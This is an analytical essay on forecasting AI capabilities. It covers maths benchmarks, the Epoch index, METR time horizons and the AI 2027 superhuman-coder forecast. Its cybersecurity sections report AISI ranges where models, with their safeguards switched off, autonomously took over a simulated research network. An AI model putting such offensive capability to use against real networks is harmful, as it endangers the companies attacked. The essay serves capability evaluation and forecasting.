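The Metaculus forecast for an AI gold medal at the Olympiad was 2028, but models reached gold-medal scores in 2025. All of them failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. In July 2026 several AI systems got a perfect score of 42, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026). The Metaculus forecast was a crowd's judgement, so its error isn't direct evidence against extrapolating from past scores. If anything, the rapid gains on the MATH benchmark were a reason to expect an earlier date.

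Progress on FrontierMath was even faster. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the benchmark's hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). GPT-5.5 later scored about 75%, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, and Astra scored 98% in September.

Some of this progress may come from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that an audit addressed errors in 42% of the original problems, and that all scores are higher on the corrected version. For comparison, teams made up of about 40 outstanding undergraduates and subject experts collectively solved 35% of the FrontierMath problems they were given. They had only four and a half hours, so specialists with several weeks might do much better.

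By mid-August 2026, AI agents had also found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and formal proof checkers had verified the results. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, this version includes an outside force acting on the fluid.

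The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, states where a particular function equals zero, and this determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. Lean can confirm that an argument proves a given statement, but people must check that it is the right statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations certified both the statement and the proof within about a day, using several independent checkers. Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may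 have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) reports that another team later compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines and also found it correct.

### Whether the Riemann proof is superhuman

A person and Claude, working together, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do in 167 years. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. But because it was joint work, it doesn't show that Claude could have done it alone.

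Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. He replaced that technique with a series of transformations, and Claude calculated how many were needed, according to Hindustan Times. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it contributed.

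Three months earlier, in August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis, though the attempt produced a related new result. A single problem like this is a poor basis for extrapolation, because the score on it would have been 0% until November and 100% after that.

Steinhardt had proposed a better test, in which a model and the mathematics faculty of a particular university would try to prove five theorems picked at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. He gave a 50% chance that the model of 2030 would prove more of them than the median professor, and faster than the median time. Random selection would show how a model does on ordinary research problems, and the professors would provide a human baseline. The Riemann proof makes it likely that a model could already pass this test, but success on one problem, with a mathematician's help, can't establish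 that.

Even a model that passed could not prove everything. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still open in early December 2026.

Proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's work. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Fields Medalist James Maynard found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and that he said no human fully understands the proof yet. A model could therefore be superhuman at finding proofs before it is good at explaining them.

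Steinhardt expected this unevenness. Evolution prepared people for seeing and moving, while models learn from text and other data, so different tasks are hard for each. He argued that by the time models match people at tasks such as understanding video, they will probably be superhuman at mathematics, programming and hacking. The evidence so far supports him. For example, the models that did well at FrontierMath in 2026 were still much weaker at chess than strong human players.

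A forecaster who waits for a model that matches people at everything will date superhuman performance too late for most individual skills. Expecting superhuman results in every skill as soon as they appear in mathematics gives dates that are too early.

### Turning an index into a benchmark score

Cotra's January forecasts covered one year. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index was then 154, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the record was rising by 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. A year's growth at that rate would bring the record to 169.5, and Cotra predicted 169.

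She then converted this figure into a score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. The index treats a score as depending on the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that FrontierMath has a difficulty of 157 and a slope of 0.145. For a model at 169,

0.145 × (169 − 157) = 1.74, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.74)) = 85%

With the same values, a model at 154 would score 39%. Cotra also took the index to imply about 85%, but she expected a score nearer 80% because progress usually slows as a benchmark approaches saturation. The formula already flattens near 100%, so she was allowing for additional slowing. That would make sense if some of the problems were faulty, as the audit later confirmed.

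Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on these tiers in June, more than six months before the deadline. Its index value was 162.5, which implies a score of only 69% with the illustrative values. With those values, a score of 87% would require an index value of about 170.

Models may have improved faster at mathematics than in general. Correcting the test may also have raised their scores above what they would have been on the January version. If errors had made one in ten of the original problems impossible to get right, 87% on the new version would equal about 78% on the old one (0.87 × 0.9). Cotra would then have predicted the score almost exactly, but expected it half a year later than it was reached.

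The index itself stayed closer to her forecast. The table shows the 2026 records, using Epoch AI data from 1 September. The last column follows a line that starts at 154 with Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025 and rises by 15.5 points a year.

| Record holder | Release (2026) | Index value | Extended line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 156.2 | 157.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.6 | 158.5 |
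| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.6 |

Fable 5 was almost exactly on the line, but no model released in the rest of June, July or August beat it. By the end of August the record of 162.5 was about 2.5 points below Epoch AI's own trend, or roughly two months of progress. That trend rises 14 points a year and reaches 169.9 on 31 December, with a 90% interval of 166.2 to 176.3. Cotra's 169 is well inside the interval, but the record would have to rise 6.5 points in four months to reach it, compared with about 4.7 at the usual rate. The September data don't include GPT-6 Astra or later models, which could have closed the gap.

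Epoch AI also revises the index as new results come in. In July it put Fable 5 at 161 and Claude Opus 5 at 159, with GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of both, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In the September data, Opus 5 was at 161.6 and Fable 5 was ahead of Sol. A revision of two or three points is small on this scale, but it equals about two months of progress and could change whether a one-year forecast comes true.

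### Ten tasks for 2026

Cotra also made predictions about two tasks in each of five categories. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do the easier task by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. The table shows her assessment on 13 August.

| Category | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
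| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film | Close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a basic visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

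Mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's expectations, games and game design were somewhat ahead, and logistics and video were about on schedule. She estimated that models were reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

Her probabilities still look reasonable. If they were accurate, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should be possible by the end of the year. By August, two of the easier tasks were clearly done, a third probably was, and the video task was close. Among the harder tasks, only the mathematics paper could plausibly be counted as done. With ten tasks, five of them in doubt or still within reach, it's hard to tell whether her forecast was accurate or slightly too cautious.

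The prediction about a mathematics paper also shows how much a result can depend on wording. Cotra at first thought that AI had clearly met it, because agents were solving real open problems. Several people objected that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. She decided that AI had met the prediction "in spirit," since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. The Riemann proof raises the same difficulty, because Alpöge released it as code and still had to write a version that people could read.

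The two AI models that helped Cotra score the tasks also disagreed. Fable 5 rated it likely that an AI had organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it, while Sol rated it unlikely. Cotra sided with Sol but recorded the result as unclear. A forecast about what AI can do is hard to settle when nobody has a strong reason to test it.

### Nine levels of human skill

Cotra's index forecast doesn't include a date when models will overtake people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to estimate that date by treating groups of people as additional models, with their own scores on the same benchmarks. The groups span nine levels, from average people to committees of domain experts.

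The lab found that a single scale doesn't work well for this. Skilled people without training in the subject scored 98% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark but 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below chance. Many models show the opposite pattern. The lab therefore gave every model and every group of people four abilities instead of one. The expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)))

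Here a₁ to a₄ are the test-taker's abilities, w₁ to w₄ are the weights the benchmark gives them, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from guessing. On a four-option exam, g is 0.25, so if the weighted abilities add up to d, the expected score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. Because the abilities are added, a strong one can make up for a weak one. This version predicted held-out scores much better than the single scale did.

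The lab tracked the best model's ability on each axis and extended its rate of improvement over 18 months. The crossing date is when the extended line reaches a human level. The abilities are uncertain, so the lab repeated the calculation for many plausible sets of values and reported the median date.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT (visual puzzles) | Probably above average people, below experts | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
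| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index (freelance projects), GBAEval | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (biology and chemistry) | Above every human level | Already passed |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and similar tests | Not tested recently | None |

The lab's earlier forecast, based on a single scale, was that models would reach the level of top performers in October 2027. The new dates range from years ago to mid-2028, depending on the skill. An average across skills can therefore be a poor guide to any one of them.

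The scientific result also shows that scoring "above every human level" can mean little. By this measure, every model since 2023 was ahead of all nine groups, even though the early models were far less capable than working scientists. The lab says this is because the tests mostly reward remembering facts from a whole field. On the chemistry test, experts with doctorates scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

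### How much the dates depend on the human data

The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark. To fill the gaps, it assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that committees are at least as good as their members. It also assumed that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last.

These assumptions matter most where nobody tested the relevant people. In the lab's data, no domain experts or top performers took any of the three benchmarks that define fluid intelligence. The forecast that models will overtake top performers in mid-2028 therefore depends heavily on assumptions and on results from other tests. None of the three benchmarks that define agentic capabilities has a human score.

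The lab ran its calculation ten times, and four runs placed the human levels differently while fitting the scores equally well. In those four runs, models were about to pass every human level in agentic capabilities, but were still below average people in fluid intelligence. On the agentic axis, the human levels were 2.71 units lower on average. If models gained two units a year (an invented figure), that difference would move the date they pass a human level by 16 months.

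The choice of scale can move a date even further. Take ARC-AGI-2, on which the best score rose from 92.5% in July 2026 to 95.8% in November. The lab's human panel scored 99.9%. In percentage points, models gained 3.3 in four months and have 4.1 to go, so they would match the panel in five months:

4 × (99.9 − 95.8) / (95.8 − 92.5) = 5.0 months

In log-odds, the model scores are 2.51 and 3.13, and the panel's is 6.91. Models gained about 0.62 in four months and have 3.78 to go, so matching the panel would take about 25 months:

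4 × (6.91 − 3.13) / (3.13 − 2.51) ≈ 25 months

The predicted date moves from April 2027 to December 2028. It also becomes very sensitive to the human score, because log-odds magnify differences between scores near 100%.

| Human score to match | Extending percentages | Extending log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | March 2027 | September 2027 |
| 99.9% | April 2027 | December 2028 |

The 99.9% is probably a perfect score that the lab lowered slightly because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. It also comes from a panel, which can get credit for a puzzle that most of its members failed. Models had long before passed the average person's score of 60%. A forecaster using this benchmark can therefore place the crossing in the past or two years in the future, depending on which people and which scale they choose.

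Extending a trend in log-odds can give an earlier date than extending it in percentages. If a model's score rises from 10% to 20% in a year and experts score 80%, the percentage trend reaches the expert score in six more years and the log-odds trend in 3.4. Extending percentages tends to underestimate future progress when scores are low and overestimate it when they are near the maximum. Log-odds are usually the safer choice for a long forecast, but they don't correct for faulty questions that make the human score unreachable.

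### Which forecasts were too cautious and which too bold

The forecasts for mathematics were too late, by three years for the Olympiad medal and about half a year for FrontierMath. Steinhardt's date of 2030 for AI to beat most professional mathematicians at proving theorems is probably too late as well.

One reason is that progress sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI estimates that the record on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Extending the earlier rate from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127.6 gives a forecast of about 146 for June 2026. The actual record was 162.5, so after two years the forecast would have been more than a year behind. A first-order forecast will miss a change like this unless the forecaster has some other reason to expect it.

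Mathematics probably gained more than most subjects because software can check the answers. Steinhardt identified this advantage for both mathematics and hacking in 2023, but the Metaculus date he cited was still far too late. A forecaster could have allowed for this advantage by expecting both skills to improve faster than the general trend.

Other forecasts overestimated progress. In December 2024 Cotra predicted scores on several benchmarks for the end of 2025, and nearly all of her predictions were too high. The exception was the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, where her prediction was too low. The best score there jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she registered her forecast. No single adjustment to the overall pace of progress she expected could have corrected both errors.

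The 2026 milestones also don't justify expecting equally fast progress in every skill. Cotra points out that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. In the same summer that models got perfect scores at the Olympiad, she considered AI far from being able to organise a wedding, though there is clearly demand for it. That task requires months of dealing with suppliers and guests, and mistakes may not show up until the day itself.

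## Task length as a forecasting measure in cybersecurity

A benchmark score can't rise above 100%, so extending a trend in scores requires guessing how progress will slow near the top. METR avoids this by measuring progress in task length. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it can complete with a stated probability. The horizon can grow from minutes to weeks, if someone can supply tasks that long. In hacking, estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from 4.7 to 9.8 months, but in spring 2026 a new model far exceeded what any of them implied.

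### From timed experts to a doubling time

METR starts by timing people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

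chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person takes to do a task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and a is a slope that sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that a task's difficulty is based on how long people take to do it.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.7. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7 × 2)) = 80%. The model's 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

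To find a trend, researchers take the models that were the best when they came out and plot their horizons against their release dates, on an axis where each doubling takes up the same space. If the points lie close to a straight line, growth is exponential, and any two points on the line give the doubling time:

doubling time = months between the points / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon)

A line that rises from 15 minutes to 2 hours in 15 months has gone through three doublings, one every 5 months.

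A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

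A long time horizon also doesn't prove superhuman skill. METR calculates a task's length from successful human attempts, so a model that completes 80% of 12-hour tasks could still be less reliable than a good specialist.

### How fast the hacking horizon has doubled

In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), the software engineer Sean Peters applied METR's method to five sets of tasks. The shortest tasks were single commands that take an expert less than a second, and the longest was a contest problem that took the first successful team 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months since 2019.

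Peters later helped form Lyptus Research, a non-profit that repeated the exercise in 2026 with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

AISI has estimated the doubling time twice using its own tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports estimates of 8 months from November 2025 and 4.7 months from February 2026. The table compares these figures with METR's trend for software.

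| Estimate | Tasks and limit per task | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 552 tasks, up to 25 tool calls | 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | 291 tasks, 2 million tokens | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | 291 tasks, 2 million tokens | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
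| AISI, November 2025 | AISI's own tasks | 50% and 80% | 2023 to 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | AISI's own tasks, 2.5 million tokens | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software | Over 100 software tasks | 50% | Since 2019 | 6.4 months | 3.6 times |
| METR, software (AISI's calculation) | Over 100 software tasks | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

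The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the period chosen. Lyptus got 9.8 or 5.7 months from the same study, depending on the trend line's start date. AISI's two figures also cover different periods, and the second starts when reasoning models appeared, so the fall from 8 months to 4.7 doesn't mean that progress sped up that much between November and February. AISI also changed how it set task lengths. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gives 8 months as an upper bound, relied on experts' estimates, whereas AISI had timed people on over a third of the tasks behind the later figure.

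Peters's and Lyptus's estimates of growth since 2019 differ by almost a factor of two, even though they cover the same period. The most likely reason is the early data points in Peters's study. Peters assumed that the two oldest models would score zero on every hacking challenge, and estimated most of the human times with help from AI. If the early horizons were too short, growth would look too fast.

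Horizons from different studies are even harder to compare than doubling times. The best models in Peters's study had a horizon of 6 minutes in June 2025, and the best in Lyptus's had one of about 3.2 hours in February 2026. Those figures imply five doublings in eight months, far faster than either study found within its own data. Most of that gap must come from differences in tasks, limits and human completion times. For example, Peters used winning times from elite contests for some tasks, and faster human times make a model's horizon shorter.

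### A shared pace is weak evidence of transfer

Since late 2024, the horizon has doubled every 4.7 months in hacking and every 4.2 months in software. The difference is too small to mean much, because AISI's hacking estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model is left out. We would expect similar rates if programming practice makes models better at hacking.

The software and cybersecurity trends would probably keep pace even without transfer. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, which according to AISI include mathematics and visual computer use. Since skills further from programming grow in much the same way, there is little reason to credit programming practice for the similar growth in hacking. METR's software tasks also include some cybersecurity tasks, so the two trends partly measure the same thing.

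Several common causes could explain both curves. Peters thinks they reflect larger models, better training methods and more computing time per answer. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the software trend, links the recent speed to growth in reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown once such training uses a large share of computing budgets. AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on the company's general index had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it considers that share very uncertain.

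Parallel trends can help a forecaster whatever their cause. Peters's 6-minute horizon for hacking was about a tenth of METR's horizon for software. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so at five months per doubling, AI would reach any given task length in hacking about 17 months after reaching it in software. The true delay is probably shorter, because the fast human times account for some of the gap.

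### The extrapolation that failed

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025. AISI estimated that it would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with 2.5 million tokens per task. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, or 720 minutes, so reaching it would take

log₂(720 / 16) = 5.5 doublings

If task length doubles every 8 months, that will take 44 months, until May 2029, but if it doubles every 4.7 months, it will take 26 months, until November 2027.

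Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) covered new results from AISI, which has six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. By mid-May 2026, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview had completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed five of them every time.

A perfect record on six tasks doesn't prove that Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 12 hours. A model able to solve only 61% of such tasks would have a 5% chance of solving all six. But even on this pessimistic reading, the forecast was far off. With the slope of 0.7 from the earlier example, a model that solves 61% of ten-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of about four hours, and under the faster trend a four-hour horizon was still 18 months away.

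Errors in the human time estimates can't easily explain it either. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would have grown from 16 minutes to about 45 minutes in seven months. The trend would have held only if the tasks that AISI lists at 8 to 12 hours take an expert about 45 minutes.

The general acceleration at Anthropic explains part of the forecast error. If progress in hacking had also sped up by a factor of 1.9, the doubling time would have fallen from 4.7 months to 2.5, and 5.5 doublings would have taken about 14 months, still twice as long as they actually took. The rest may have been a one-off jump. In May, AISI could not tell whether the change was an isolated break or a new, faster trend.

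### Why nobody could measure the new horizon

AISI could no longer use its tasks to calculate a horizon for Mythos Preview and draw a new line. A curve of success against task length requires failures as well as successes. Mythos Preview solved even the longest tasks, so the results don't show where its success would start to fall, and its horizon could be 15 hours or 150.

METR had the same trouble with software. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). At 4.2 months per doubling, that interval spans about 16 months of progress. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. Small choices in the analysis also start to matter. METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake and lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about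 six weeks of progress.

Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. At $60 an hour, the professional rate in the university network test, paying ten people to attempt a one-month task (160 working hours) would cost $96,000. AISI timed only a few people on its six longest tasks.

Errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans affect a trend less than they affect a single horizon. If every task takes half as long as researchers thought, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that grows with task length could distort the trend itself. If METR gave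 its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and the sample of people is small and biased, so we can learn almost nothing about real work from the horizons. That goes too far if a forecaster only wants to know whether models are improving at such tasks, but it is a fair objection to treating a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of a professional's job. METR acknowledges that few of its tasks penalize mistakes and none involve other agents, and both matter when a hacker faces a defender.

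METR has since added tasks that it thinks take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), exponential growth continued for some skills, but models did worse where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

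### The limit on tokens

A model's time horizon also depends on how many tokens it may use per task. The Decoder reports that Lyptus measured GPT-5.3 Codex at 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and at 10.5 hours with 10 million. That increase is 1.8 doublings, equal to about ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate of 5.7 months per doubling.

Some of that gain may come from retrying tasks rather than from the higher token limit. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, says that Lyptus re-ran only the tasks the model had failed. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a second try after each failure raises its success rate to 75%, even at the same token limit. A cleaner comparison would run every task afresh at both limits.

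AISI keeps its token limit at 2.5 million so it can compare old and new models. Without the limit, the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. For example, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task on every attempt after AISI removed the limit.

The limit of 2.5 million tokens also allows very little spending. GPT-6.2 Astra's costs in a later AISI test work out to about $2.30 per million tokens, so 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6. An expert paid $60 an hour would cost $720 for a 12-hour task. Newer models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a trend measured at a fixed limit understates how quickly the capabilities of an attacker with a realistic budget would grow.

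### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones", AISI spent five months building a much harder cyber range called Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*).

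Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, automatic protection on its machines, and no deliberately planted way in. A model starts with a connection to the network but no login details. To succeed, it must recover a scrambled form of the password for the research section's main administrator account. AISI gave the models this goal and no hints.

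| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

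The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that no security team, human or AI, was watching the network, and that AISI had switched off one set of Windows defences because it worked badly in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside.

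*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is reasonable for what the models did inside the network, since bigger budgets or human help could only have improved it. It doesn't hold for a complete attack from outside, because the mistake let the models skip the first stage. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

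### What a range can add to a forecast

A cyber range can expose differences between models that shorter tests miss. Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100% on its short simulations of network attacks. On the Zero Energy range, Sol failed every run, while Astra succeeded in every run it completed. A forecaster who saw only the short tests would have thought the two models nearly equal.

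But one range gives little information about the rate of progress. Sol came out in July and Astra in September, so the ability to solve Zero Energy arrived between those releases. The result doesn't show how close Sol came or how far past the threshold Astra is. Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a success rate of at least 78% on this network, but repeated runs on one network are weak evidence of a model's chances on others. Even if we had a good estimate of how long experts would need to solve Zero Energy, it would add only one long task to the time horizon curve.

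Time and cost can still distinguish models that all complete the same task. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 36% of its predecessor's time and 39% of its cost. If AISI keeps running new models on Zero Energy, those figures could form a trend of their own. Having experts attempt the same network would provide a human baseline.

Forecasting real attacks is harder because real networks have people defending them. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now need active defenders, although such tests cost much more and their results depend on how skilled the defenders are. On the other hand, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said Zero Energy, the company AISI invented, may be more secure than many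 live networks. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

Haigh's own forecast uses the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, instead of a doubling time. AISI estimates this lag at four to six months, and Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Since Astra was released in September 2026, AISI's estimate would put the match between January and March 2027.

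## The superhuman coder: forecasting a job instead of a test

A programmer's job has no rating or score that a forecaster can extrapolate. In April 2025, a small group of forecasters nevertheless tried to predict when AI would be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. Their forecast accompanied AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over coding in 2027 and AI research soon afterwards.

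*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives the dates, along with estimates from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. The scenario is separate from the forecast. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, that the writers wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed scenario could be. Its overall timeline was close to what its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered the median outcome when they started writing.

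### What counts as a superhuman coder

A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The company must be able to run 30 copies for every research engineer it employs, using 5% of its computing budget. On average, each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. At a company with 200 research engineers, 6,000 copies would do as much coding as 180,000 engineers who each matched the company's best.

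The requirement for speed and numbers pushes the date back. Lifland estimated that going from a system that codes as well as the best engineers, at human speed and cost, to a superhuman coder would take another 6.9 months, with an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months. The date also depends on the share of the computing budget allowed. If the cost of running a given model halved every three months (an invented figure), allowing 10% of the budget instead of 5% would bring the date three months closer.

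The system must also handle coding in every researcher's area of expertise, and Lifland allowed 1.7 months for learning the company's own specialised projects. Other parts of the definition make the date earlier. The system must write the code for an experiment but does not have to decide which experiments are worth running. It can also be a model that the company has not released, which Lifland and Jurkovic thought would bring the date forward by about 1.2 months.

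### The first model: extending the time horizon

The simpler of the two models extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. It starts in March 2025, when the best model had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and uses a median doubling time of 4.5 months.

The forecaster then has to decide how long a horizon the job requires. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real tasks that take about six months. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so he set the requirement at ten years on METR's scale, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months.

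They also disagreed with a plain exponential. Each gave it a probability of about a half, and gave 40% to 45% to a faster curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

The table shows this calculation for both requirements, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year. The calculation adds four months for speed and cost and subtracts 1.2 months for the internal lead.

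| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | Early 2029 | Late 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2028 |

The full model also accounted for AI speeding up its own development. It ran thousands of times, drawing each quantity at random from its range. Both forecasters got a median of 2027.

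### A curve that reaches infinity

On the faster curve, all the doublings together take no more than 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, however many are needed. The horizon would become infinite by about the end of 2028, so even requiring a horizon of a million years would delay the forecast very little.

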